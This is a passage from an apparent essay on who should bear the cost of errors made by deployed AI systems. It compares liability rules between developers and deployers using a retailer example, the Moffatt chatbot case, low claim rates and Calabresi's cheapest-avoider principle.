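In the example, this rule gives the worst result. The retailer is responsible only for the 20 errors caused by its old page, which cost it $10,000. The approved text would cost the retailer $10,000 and save it $9,000, so it doesn't adopt the text. The developer pays $90,000 but can't rewrite the retailer's website. The developer could offer the retailer a discount for adopting the text, and both would gain, but it would have to arrange this with every deployer. Someone would also have to work out what caused each $500 error, which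 could easily cost more than $500.

### When few people claim

The table's least realistic assumption is that every customer claims. Moffatt waited 15 months for C$812.02, and many people would have given up. If fewer than about one in nine misled customers claimed, even a deployer that had to pay every claim in full would save money by leaving the error in place. Legal action by consumer organisations, like the case in Hamm, and fines from regulators can help because they don't depend on individual customers suing.

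Which party can prevent the loss at the lowest cost also depends on the task. If a lawyer's research tool invents a court decision, the lawyer can discover this in minutes, while the developer would have to prevent every invented decision in advance. Calabresi's rule therefore puts the loss on the lawyer, while a rule based on the type of error puts it on the developer.
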